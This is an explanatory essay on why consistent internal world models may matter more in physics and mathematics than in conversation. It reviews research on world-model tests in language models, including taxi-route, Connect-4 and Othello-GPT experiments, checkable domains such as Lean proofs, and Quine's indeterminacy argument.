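# Why consistent internal world models matter more in physics and mathematics than in natural language

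## World models, consistency and checkable domains

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train a large neural network on next-token prediction, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in enormous amounts of writing. The finished network takes any sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could follow. It produces sentences, proofs and computer programs by repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text. Developers usually then train it further on people's ratings of its answers or on problems with known solutions.

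Nothing in this exercise refers to the things the text is about. A network that completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" scores the same whether it holds something like a map of Europe or only a large stock of phrases. Researchers have argued for years about which description is closer to the truth. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which natural language processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

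A world model is the internal picture that a system might hold of its subject. It seems plausible that contradictions within this picture do more harm in physics and mathematics than in conversation. Testing that idea requires definitions of "world model" and "consistency", and an account of how anyone tells a right answer from a wrong one.

### From Craik's small-scale model to states and mappings

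The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out actions on the model before trying them in the world. In Craik's account, the organism translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into events. One example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rises and falls very nearly as the water does at a given place. Craik called what the machine and the tide have in common their "relation-structure".

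The same chapter contains an early version of the idea of consistency. Craik wrote that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct kinds of thing. He also wrote that if patterns in a brain represent A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, they cannot all stay active together.

AI researchers took up the idea in the 1960s with systems such as SHRDLU, which answered questions about a toy world of blocks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned it by the late 1980s, and deep learning later revived it, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Researchers still use the term "world model" in several ways. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines one as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how an agent's actions affect the change. *From Tokens to States* (2026) formalizes this as a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*,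 a transition function *T* that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states.

By that definition, every language model is already a world model, as the same paper points out. The state is the whole text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This fits the definition exactly, so the definition alone is a weak requirement. A system whose state is its entire history never has to recognize when two histories lead to the same situation, and that recognition is most of what makes a model useful.

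*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a state space Φ and a mapping φ that assigns each input *x* to a state φ(*x*). A state includes everything about a situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, that means the position of the pieces, whose move it is and a few other facts, such as whether castling is still allowed. Many different games can reach the same state, and φ maps them all to that state. The definition should also include the rules by which states change and require the system to use its representation when it produces outputs, because an unused representation does not model anything.

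World models also differ in the range of questions they can answer. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. A lookup table holds only memorised answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that models forces can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

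### A walker on a line

Consistency can be defined exactly in a very small world. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. At each step it moves left, stays put or moves right, but it cannot move left from 1 or right from 5. A network receives only the list of moves, not the walker's positions.

| Moves so far | Position | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | left, stay, right |
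| right, right, left | 2 | left, stay, right |
| right, right | 3 | left, stay, right |
| right, right, right, right | 5 | left, stay |

"Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Whatever can happen after one history can happen after the other, so a network with a consistent world model must treat the two alike. Vafa and colleagues call this respecting state, meaning that if φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*), the predictions for *x* and *x′* should agree. The network should also distinguish state, meaning that histories with different end positions should typically lead to different predictions when the task depends on position. Both properties are needed because a network that gave the same answer to every question would respect state perfectly, even though its answers would carry no information about the walker's position.

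The table also shows why inconsistency can go unnoticed. Positions 2 and 3 allow exactly the same next moves, so a network that fails to distinguish them will not make an illegal move on the next step. The error appears only in longer sequences, such as "left, left", which is legal from 3 but illegal from 2. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, base their tests on a general form of this fact, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, once states that always behave identically are merged, some sequence of moves distinguishes any two that remain, though that sequence may not be short.

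In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on random walks along a line of positions, each walk 100 moves long. With five positions, the move that each network ranked first was always legal. The researchers then gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the networks briefly on a few labelled histories, and tested whether new histories that ended at the same position received the same label. On a scale from 0 (no information about position) to 1 (perfect), the transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.48, and an older recurrent design called an LSTM scored 0.78. These networks were trained only on walks, so their scores don't estimate how a modern chatbot would do. But they show that, even on a line with five points, a network can always rank a legal move first without consistently giving the same label to histories that end at the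 same position.

### Consistent, correct and human-like

A consistent world model can still be wrong. Imagine a network that counts the walker's steps perfectly but treats the line as having six positions. It never confuses two positions, and it handles "right" and "right, right, left" identically. But it also allows "right" at position 5, where the real line stops. A world model is correct if its states and rules match those of the real domain. Any correct model is also consistent, since the real walker is never in two places at once.

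A world model can be consistent and correct without resembling the human picture. In Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, people describe a square as black, white or empty. A network could instead store each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so that every label flips after each turn. This loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the labels back to black and white. Vafa and colleagues note that earlier researchers tested both descriptions and got different results. Human-like pictures can also be wrong. Many people, for example, expect a heavy ball to fall faster than a light one even in a vacuum.

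### What makes a domain checkable

A domain is checkable if a fixed procedure can decide whether an output is right. The procedure, or the program that carries it out, is called the checker. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at the same time, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and the verdict ranks solutions as well as passing or failing them. Solving a sudoku has at least the first four. Other tasks are harder to check. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing one takes a moment.

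Mathematicians establish claims by proof, and software can now check those proofs. Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a small core program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects each logical step. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original human proof at roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents produced the Lean proof in 24 days, and it is about 43 million lines long. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization uncovered a problem in a published argument, which they had to work around.

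Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives a few lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Any competent reader would spot that error. But for the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of the final statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, which are some of the groups in the classification.

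Results in physics can be checked by calculation and by experiment. A calculation, which a simulator can do quickly, shows whether a result follows from the equations. Checking whether those equations describe the world takes an experiment, which is slower, costs more and gives a result with a margin of error. An engineer can calculate the load on Craik's imagined bridge at a desk, but testing that calculation requires a train to cross the bridge.

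Games are simpler because their rules define the whole world, so whether a move is legal isn't a matter of opinion. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a chess network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one to make.

No procedure decides whether a conversational reply, such as one to a grieving friend, was right. People can say that one reply is slightly or much better than another, and they agree some of the time. Developers therefore often train a second network, a reward model, to predict human preferences, and use its scores in place of a verifier's verdict. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reward models with verifiers on models of a few billion parameters. Improvement on open-ended prompts depended on having a reward model, and a verifier soon stopped helping. Improvement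 in mathematics and code hardly depended on the choice of signal.

Some subjects are easier to check than others, but a single subject can contain both checkable and uncheckable questions. In natural language, a checker can reliably tell whether a sonnet keeps to its rhyme scheme or whether a date is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual questions, with a database lookup as the checker, alongside mathematics, code, formal logic and games. Physicists and mathematicians, for their part, often make judgements that no program can confirm, such as which problem is worth several years of work.

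Passing a check doesn't always mean completing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with automatic rewards, rates tasks by how much the check can differ from the goal. Mathematics rates well. Although a program can inspect a finished web form, filling in forms rates poorly because a network can earn reward for intermediate steps without completing the task.

### How researchers look for a world model

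One way to test a network's world model is to examine only its behaviour. A researcher gives the network two histories that lead to the same state and compares what it produces next. Using this approach, Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that a network whose directions through Manhattan were almost always valid implied a street map full of impossible streets. Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks more directly, using an opponent that plays only legal moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply. None of their 24 networks was sound, but how often the opponent succeeded depended heavily on how it chose its moves. Against a network trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games, an opponent that played the network's own most likely moves succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts, while one that chose each move to maximise the probability of an illegal reply succeeded in 97 per cent.

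Researchers can also look for a world model inside the network by training a probe, a small predictor, usually a linear function, that reads a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which the activity of a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Their definition of a world model also uses a probe. Let α turn the world *w* into input data, *f* turn the data into internal activity, *g* be the probe, and φ give a simple description of the world. The network contains a world model if *g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), meaning that the probe recovers the description from the activity.

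Li and colleagues prefer probing a network's internal activity to judging it by behaviour, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up move sequences in a table, and few would say that the table models the game. But probes can mislead too. If an equally simple function could read the same quantity directly from the input, the probe's success comes from the data rather than from anything interesting the network has learned. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the internal activity so that it encodes a different board, then check whether the moves change to match. Several studies of Othello networks reported that they do, but Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess networks, the board a probe recovered played no causal role in the next move.

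Neither behavioural tests nor probes are enough on their own. Behavioural tests show whether a network treats equivalent cases the same way, but not how it does so. A probe may find a clear representation of the board inside the network that has no effect on the moves it makes.

### Three senses of "matter more"

People who say that consistency matters more in physics and mathematics may mean that inconsistency is easier to see there. A contradiction in a proof is a definite error, and a checker can point to the line. In conversation, a listener may take an answer that fits badly with an earlier one as a change of emphasis.

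People who say that consistent world models matter more in physics and mathematics may mean that nobody can do the work without one. A calculation that gives the Sun one mass in the first line and another in the third will usually fail, whereas a short story can still work if a character's eyes change colour. How far this holds for neural networks is an empirical question without an obvious answer. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately, but found no sign that its predictions relied on Newton's law of gravitation.

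The claim that consistency matters more in physics and mathematics may also mean that people have more reason to rely on it there. Lives depend on engineers' calculations, but people also act on medical and legal advice given in plain language, so this sense favours physics less clearly than it first appears to. The different senses of "matters more" can also conflict, because a checker that makes errors easy to see may also make consistency less necessary by discarding those errors.

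One view is that strict rules expose an inconsistent world model, because a single illegal step reveals the inconsistency. Another is that conversation can hide a world model unlike ours because, as Keyon Vafa remarks in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, people naturally take human-sounding speech as a sign of a human-like mental model. By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder quoted by Mitchell, calls text "a projection of the world". On this view, learning to predict language forces a model towards the human picture of the world. A fourth view is that a checker can replace a consistent world model, because a system that guesses often enough and keeps only the guesses that pass the check, as Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve, may reach right answers without one.

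## The view that strict rules expose an inconsistent world model

Most steps in a proof or calculation rely on earlier ones. Suppose a network gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and nothing later repairs them. The probability that a chain of *n* steps contains no mistake is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 10 steps, 37 per cent for 100 and roughly one in 23,000 for 1,000. A proof with one false line in a hundred is invalid, whereas a long conversational reply with one false detail in a hundred is still mostly good.

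This is the simplest argument for the view, and probably the weakest. If a system is 99 per cent accurate per step but finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent, and it completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. Errors of every kind also compound. A program could track the walker on the line perfectly, print a random wrong symbol once in a hundred steps, and fail long tasks just as often as a program that confuses positions at the same rate. Failure on long tasks is therefore a sign that something is wrong, but not that the world model is inconsistent.

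A contradiction does more damage than an ordinary mistake because in classical logic, which nearly all mathematicians use, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a proof contains both a statement P and its denial, not-P. Since P holds, "P or Q" also holds for any statement Q. But not-P rules out P, so Q must hold. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A shorter version in arithmetic starts from 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal.

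A contradictory mathematical theory is useless because it no longer separates true statements from false ones. The effect of a contradiction on a neural network is less clear, because a network does not work out every consequence of what it represents and may never use both halves of the contradiction in the same argument. A proof checker exposes a contradiction in the network's reasoning only if the starting assumptions are consistent. Given contradictory assumptions, Lean's kernel will correctly accept a proof of any statement.

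The view is persuasive mainly because statements in physics and mathematics have many exact consequences. If the Sun were five per cent heavier and the planets kept orbits of the same size, every planet's year would be about 2.4 per cent shorter, a difference of nine days for the Earth and more than three months for Jupiter. Someone who used one solar mass for the Earth and another for Jupiter would break Kepler's third law, by which the square of a planet's year divided by the cube of its average distance from the Sun is almost the same for all the planets. A false belief about a friend's mood also has consequences, but few of them are exact enough to contradict anything. Anyone who checks enough consequences of an inconsistent model in physics will find the fault, but it is hard to know how many are enough.

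### Why near-perfect moves prove little

The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves will expose a confusion between them, but the sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues (2024) used a variant of Connect-4 to show how badly a short test can mislead.

In their game, two players drop discs into the seven columns of a tall grid until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose a program ignores the state and always gives each column a probability of one in seven. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent. Any move is legal in those states. The program would therefore score nearly full marks on a test of whether its next move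 is legal, although it has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the complete world model if its next-move predictions are exactly right after every legal history. A model that scores between 99 and 100 per cent can still have an inconsistent one.

Their metrics look beyond the next move. Take two histories, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that lead to the states *q*₁ and *q*₂. Let D be the set of all move sequences that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and let B, the boundary, contain the shortest ones: those that both states allow up to the last move, which only *q*₁ allows. Let D′ and B′ be the corresponding sets for the model, with "legal" replaced by "accepted", meaning that the model gives each move in the sequence a probability above some threshold, normally 1 per cent. Then:

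boundary recall = |B ∩ D′| / |B|

boundary precision = |B′ ∩ D| / |B′|

Recall is the share of real differences between two states that the model's predictions reflect. Precision is the share of predicted differences that are real.

The distinction test applies both formulas to histories that lead to different states. The compression test uses histories that lead to the same state, where no real difference exists, so the model scores 1 if B′ is empty and 0 otherwise. The program that guesses columns at random accepts the same sequences after every history, so D′ is empty. It therefore gets a perfect compression score, but its boundary recall is zero for every pair of different boards.

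There are too many possible sequences to test them all. For one pair of boards in the Connect-4 example, the shortest distinguishing sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the two. The researchers therefore sampled continuations, normally 30 for each pair of histories. The model failed the compression test if it accepted even one continuation after one history and rejected it after the other, so more samples could only have lowered its compression scores.

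### Directions through Manhattan

The best-known application of these metrics is to taxi directions. Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides from early 2014 and reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. The data didn't include the routes, so the researchers generated three sets of their own: 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths computed after adding imaginary traffic to the streets, and 91 million random walks that ignored the rides.

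Each network received an origin, a destination and a string of directions, and learned to predict the next direction. It received no map. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The network trained on the shortest paths had 89 million adjustable numbers, and those trained on the other two sets of routes had 1.5 billion each.

The networks did very well on the usual tests but less well on stricter ones. Each network's top-ranked turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and between 96 and 99 per cent of complete routes between new pairs of points were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from each network's internal activity more than 90 per cent of the time.

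| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The random-walk network separated different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states in the compression test, it accepted a route after one history and rejected the same route after another history that led to the same place. Lowering the acceptance threshold from 1 per cent to one in a million raised this network's compression precision to 0.99 but cut its distinction recall to 0.11. No threshold the researchers tried gave any network good scores on both tests.

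They then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, fixed the intersections at their true positions, and used real streets wherever a route allowed it. When a route contained an impossible turn, the program added a new street, chosen to keep as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether occasional slips could produce such a map, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. This comparison answers the objection to the compounding argument because it holds the number of errors fixed and varies their pattern.

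To create the detours in the table, the paper's researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each step, after checking that a valid route to the destination still existed. The map stayed the same. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes the experiment differently. It says that the researchers "closed some streets", and Vafa says there that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67. In a harsher version of the experiment, the replacement was the legal turn that the network ranked last. The shortest-path network then scored 0.66 at a detour probability of 1 per cent, and the random-walk network scored 0.51 at 75 per cent.

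The shortest-path figure is worse than it looks. Routes in that data average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of replacement per turn, only about a third of rides would include a replaced turn. About a third of rides failed, so by this rough estimate a single unexpected turn was enough to ruin almost any ride. The MIT account also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail. That is too strong for the random-walk network, whose performance barely dropped until the researchers replaced most of its turns.

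So a network can give excellent directions without a consistent world model, as long as the rides resemble those it learned from. The inconsistency matters once the taxi leaves the expected route.

### Inside the random-walk network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks had not come close to recovering the street map. Two years later, however, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and found that it had a faithful map but sometimes failed to track its position on it.

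For each intersection, the researchers computed the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to the taxi being there. These directions let them identify the taxi's current position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also altered the activity to encode an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then output the turn from there to the destination in at least one ride, so it was using the representation. The network also represented streets, though less clearly. When the researchers inserted an intersection into the activity and supplied a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most in 77 per cent of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93 per cent.

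The network makes illegal turns because the directions it uses to represent intersections overlap. It represents more than 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network outputs a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its goal, which almost never occurred in training. The random walks used for training started a median of nine moves from their destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map had to cover a median of 32. In a sample of these longer rides, 8.5 per cent contained an illegal turn. Vafa and colleagues counted about a fifth of theirs as invalid, so many of those failures were probably rides that reached the move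 limit before the destination.

Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. They inspected 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection. In every pair, the network's activity encoded that intersection correctly after both histories, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away, with the histories unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. The score thus depends on how difficult the rest of the ride is, as well as on whether the network treats two histories alike.

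This is a serious objection to inferring a bad map from bad routes, but the network still behaves inconsistently. A passenger at a given corner can receive different directions depending on how the taxi got there. If a world model includes the process that uses the map, then the model is still faulty, but the fault is in tracking position rather than in the map. The detailed analysis also examines the most robust of the three networks. The network that learned from shortest paths, and failed after a single unexpected turn, may be much worse internally.

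Beckmann and colleagues strengthen the case against weak tests, such as checking only whether the next turn is legal. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions in the network's activity, so when the network selects the wrong intersection, the next turn is often still legal and the test misses the error.

These networks had learned only compass directions. To test language models of the time, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles in plain English about three people and three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible and asked whether a further clue could be true. It gave matching answers for every further clue they tried in only 21 per cent of cases. The best compression score in their table is 53 per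 cent, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although they write that no model exceeded 40. These scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced all of those tested. But the puzzles show that strict rules can expose inconsistent answers in ordinary English, even from a model that solves every puzzle with a fixed seating.

### The dispute over Othello

Much of the argument about world models has centred on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a reader cannot tell at a glance from a list of moves which colour each disc is.

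Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 tournament games. The top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time in the version trained on random games and 5.17 per cent of the time in the other. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, trained a new network and tested it on games that included that opening. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

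The researchers then tested whether the model's internal activity represented the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A probe made from a small neural network was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer of the random-game version, against about 26 per cent for an untrained transformer. When the researchers changed the internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe was sufficient if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

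Many people took these results as the clearest evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Othello-GPT in 2024 and found partial support for this view. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 0.99 or better on both distinction measures, and it kept producing legal games when the researchers replaced half of its moves. The version trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, and replacing one move in ten left only about 5 per cent of its games valid. Random games reach strange positions that good players avoid, which may explain the gap, but the random-game version was also trained on well over a hundred times as much data, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

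A network that passes these tests could still compute the board in a disorderly way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule of thumb covers one part of the board and ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other units have to outweigh it. On this reading, the network uses many heuristics whose combined effects usually produce the right board, rather than a general rule for flipping discs.

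Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network fits the "bag of heuristics" description. They tried to predict each unit's activity from the board with a short decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions. In one layer, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 units. Replacing such units with their decision trees left the network's moves almost as accurate as before, while deleting them reduced accuracy much more. The other units in the layer did not reduce to short rules, so the description fits roughly half of the layer.

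Whether such a bag of rules counts as a world model depends on the definition. If consistency means treating the same state alike, a network can achieve it with a thousand local rules or one general rule, provided the rules cover every case. A thousand rules are more likely to leave gaps, however, and those gaps may be in cases that few tests cover. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the random-game network gives to illegal moves, whereas Li and colleagues had checked only the top-ranked move. This probability was low in the opening and rose through the game to 7.1 per cent at move 58. The error rate therefore varies, although the compounding argument assumes it is constant. A network whose top-ranked move is almost always legal can still be unreliable late in a game if it samples from all its predictions.

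Other researchers have continued to find good evidence that models represent the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. It tested whether each model's representation of the squares could be matched to the real board without labelled examples, and some matches were up to 99 per cent accurate.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello to test whether a network that has learned to predict moves relies on the board when it learns something new. They retrained such networks to output the whole board. The boards they produced often contained wrong discs, but these wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to identify the legal next moves.

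The researchers then gave random labels to boards, trained the networks briefly on a few labelled games, and looked at how they labelled other games, as they had done with positions on a line. In all five network designs, networks already trained on Othello moves were less likely than untrained networks to label different boards differently. Part of that gap may only mean that an untrained network's answers are close to arbitrary. But in every design, the networks trained on Othello moves were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves.

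This is consistent with the near-perfect scores of 2024. The compression and distinction tests measure how a network continues a game of Othello, the task it was trained for, while the later test measures what it carries over to a new task. A network can produce entirely legal games and still rely on the list of legal moves when it has to learn something new about the board.

### Why next-token training favours the next legal move

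It is easy to see why training would produce this pattern. At each point in a game, the training program penalizes the network by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the move that came next. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so the network needs only the set of legal moves to reach the lowest possible average penalty. If two boards allow the same moves, confusing them does not raise the penalty at that step.

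Failing to distinguish the two boards can cause an error later, when the same continuation makes a move legal on one and illegal on the other. Even then, a transformer does not need to have kept the boards apart, because it can look back over the entire list of moves at every step and work out what the current prediction requires. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this ability removes the pressure to compress a history into a compact state with fixed rules for updating it. Older recurrent networks have to pass everything through such a state, which may be why they did better than the transformer on the line of five positions.

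Yet networks do learn about squares that have no bearing on the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the training signal into three parts. The first trains the network's activity at a given move to help predict the next move. The second trains that activity to store information that later predictions can use. The third arises because a transformer runs the same computation at every position. If a computation is worth learning for move 30, the network also performs it at move 10, where it may have no immediate use.

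The three parts add up to the whole signal, so the researchers could retrain an Othello network and measure how much each part contributed to its representation of the board. The immediate part helped the network represent squares that affect the next legal moves. Its effect on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero, but the two indirect parts still pushed the network to represent them. Linear probes recovered these other squares better than chance, but less well than the squares that affect the next legal moves. Rofin and colleagues can thus account for both sides of the Othello dispute, since probes can find the board in the network, but its representation is least reliable where an error would not affect the next move.

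If the training task causes the problem, changing the task should help. Teoh and colleagues add a second task, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a transformer did both tasks perfectly, its current state would contain everything about the past that bears on the future. Their trained networks were imperfect, but they formed more compact representations than ordinary next-token prediction produced. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) again used the shortest routes through Manhattan, but trained networks to predict several turns at once, which improved compression precision. Adding a task that shaped the network's internal states improved it further, and more rides were completed despite a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each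 turn.

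## The view that conversation can hide a world model unlike ours

The rules of conversation are looser than Othello's, so a remark can have many acceptable replies. Word meanings are also vague. Competent speakers disagree about who is tall and whether a dish is a soup or a stew, so a system that drew such lines in slightly odd places would seldom stand out.

Listeners also fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the example of a photographer who asks someone "to do a Napoleon". The listener works out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat, although the sentence mentions neither. People do this without noticing, for machines as well as for each other.

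A conversation also tests few consequences of any belief. Suppose a belief has 100 consequences, and a system gets five of them wrong. A conversation that covers three of the 100 at random will miss all five errors about 86 per cent of the time, and one that covers ten will miss them about 58 per cent of the time. Real conversations probably miss errors more often, because people mostly talk about common things, which training text covers best.

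A hidden world model could be consistent but draw different distinctions from ours, or it could be inconsistent. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first possibility, while most of the experimental evidence concerns the second.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic argument that how people use words doesn't settle what they mean, in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" The speaker says yes to a second rabbit and no to an owl.

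These answers fit "rabbit", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why they fit other translations equally well. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A second linguist who translated "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" would therefore expect the same answers.

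The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer may not settle the matter, because the linguist also had to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If that translation is right, a yes rules out parts, since an ear is not a foot. But if the expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker should say yes even if "gavagai" refers to parts. Philosophers still dispute whether this defence always works. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the linguist's question, while Christopher Hookway argued that someone determined enough can always adjust the rest of the translation to fit.

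Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to. He thought that all facts about meaning are facts about observable behaviour, so if behaviour does not decide between two translations, nothing does. Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence for any scientific theory also fits rival theories, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts for those theories to describe. The argument about language models depends only on the weaker claim that behaviour can fit several pictures of the world. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, though Quine would not have counted what they find there as evidence of meaning.

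*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates Quine's point in terms of world models: the same sequence of observations can produce different representations of the state. But Quine's own examples are harmless in practice. If "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" never lead to different behaviour, a person and a machine could disagree about them without either making a mistake. A machine would be more worrying if it agreed with people in ordinary conversation but differed from them in situations that rarely come up there.

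The main reply to Quine is that children learn words anyway. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows mathematically that a learner can find the right meaning among infinitely many candidates by ranking them by plausibility, and it measures how weak that ranking can be for this to work. Quine himself explained agreement between people in a similar way, arguing that evolution had given them shared standards of similarity that match patterns in their environment, as *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts. Two people who see a rabbit both find the whole animal more natural to name than a stage in its life.

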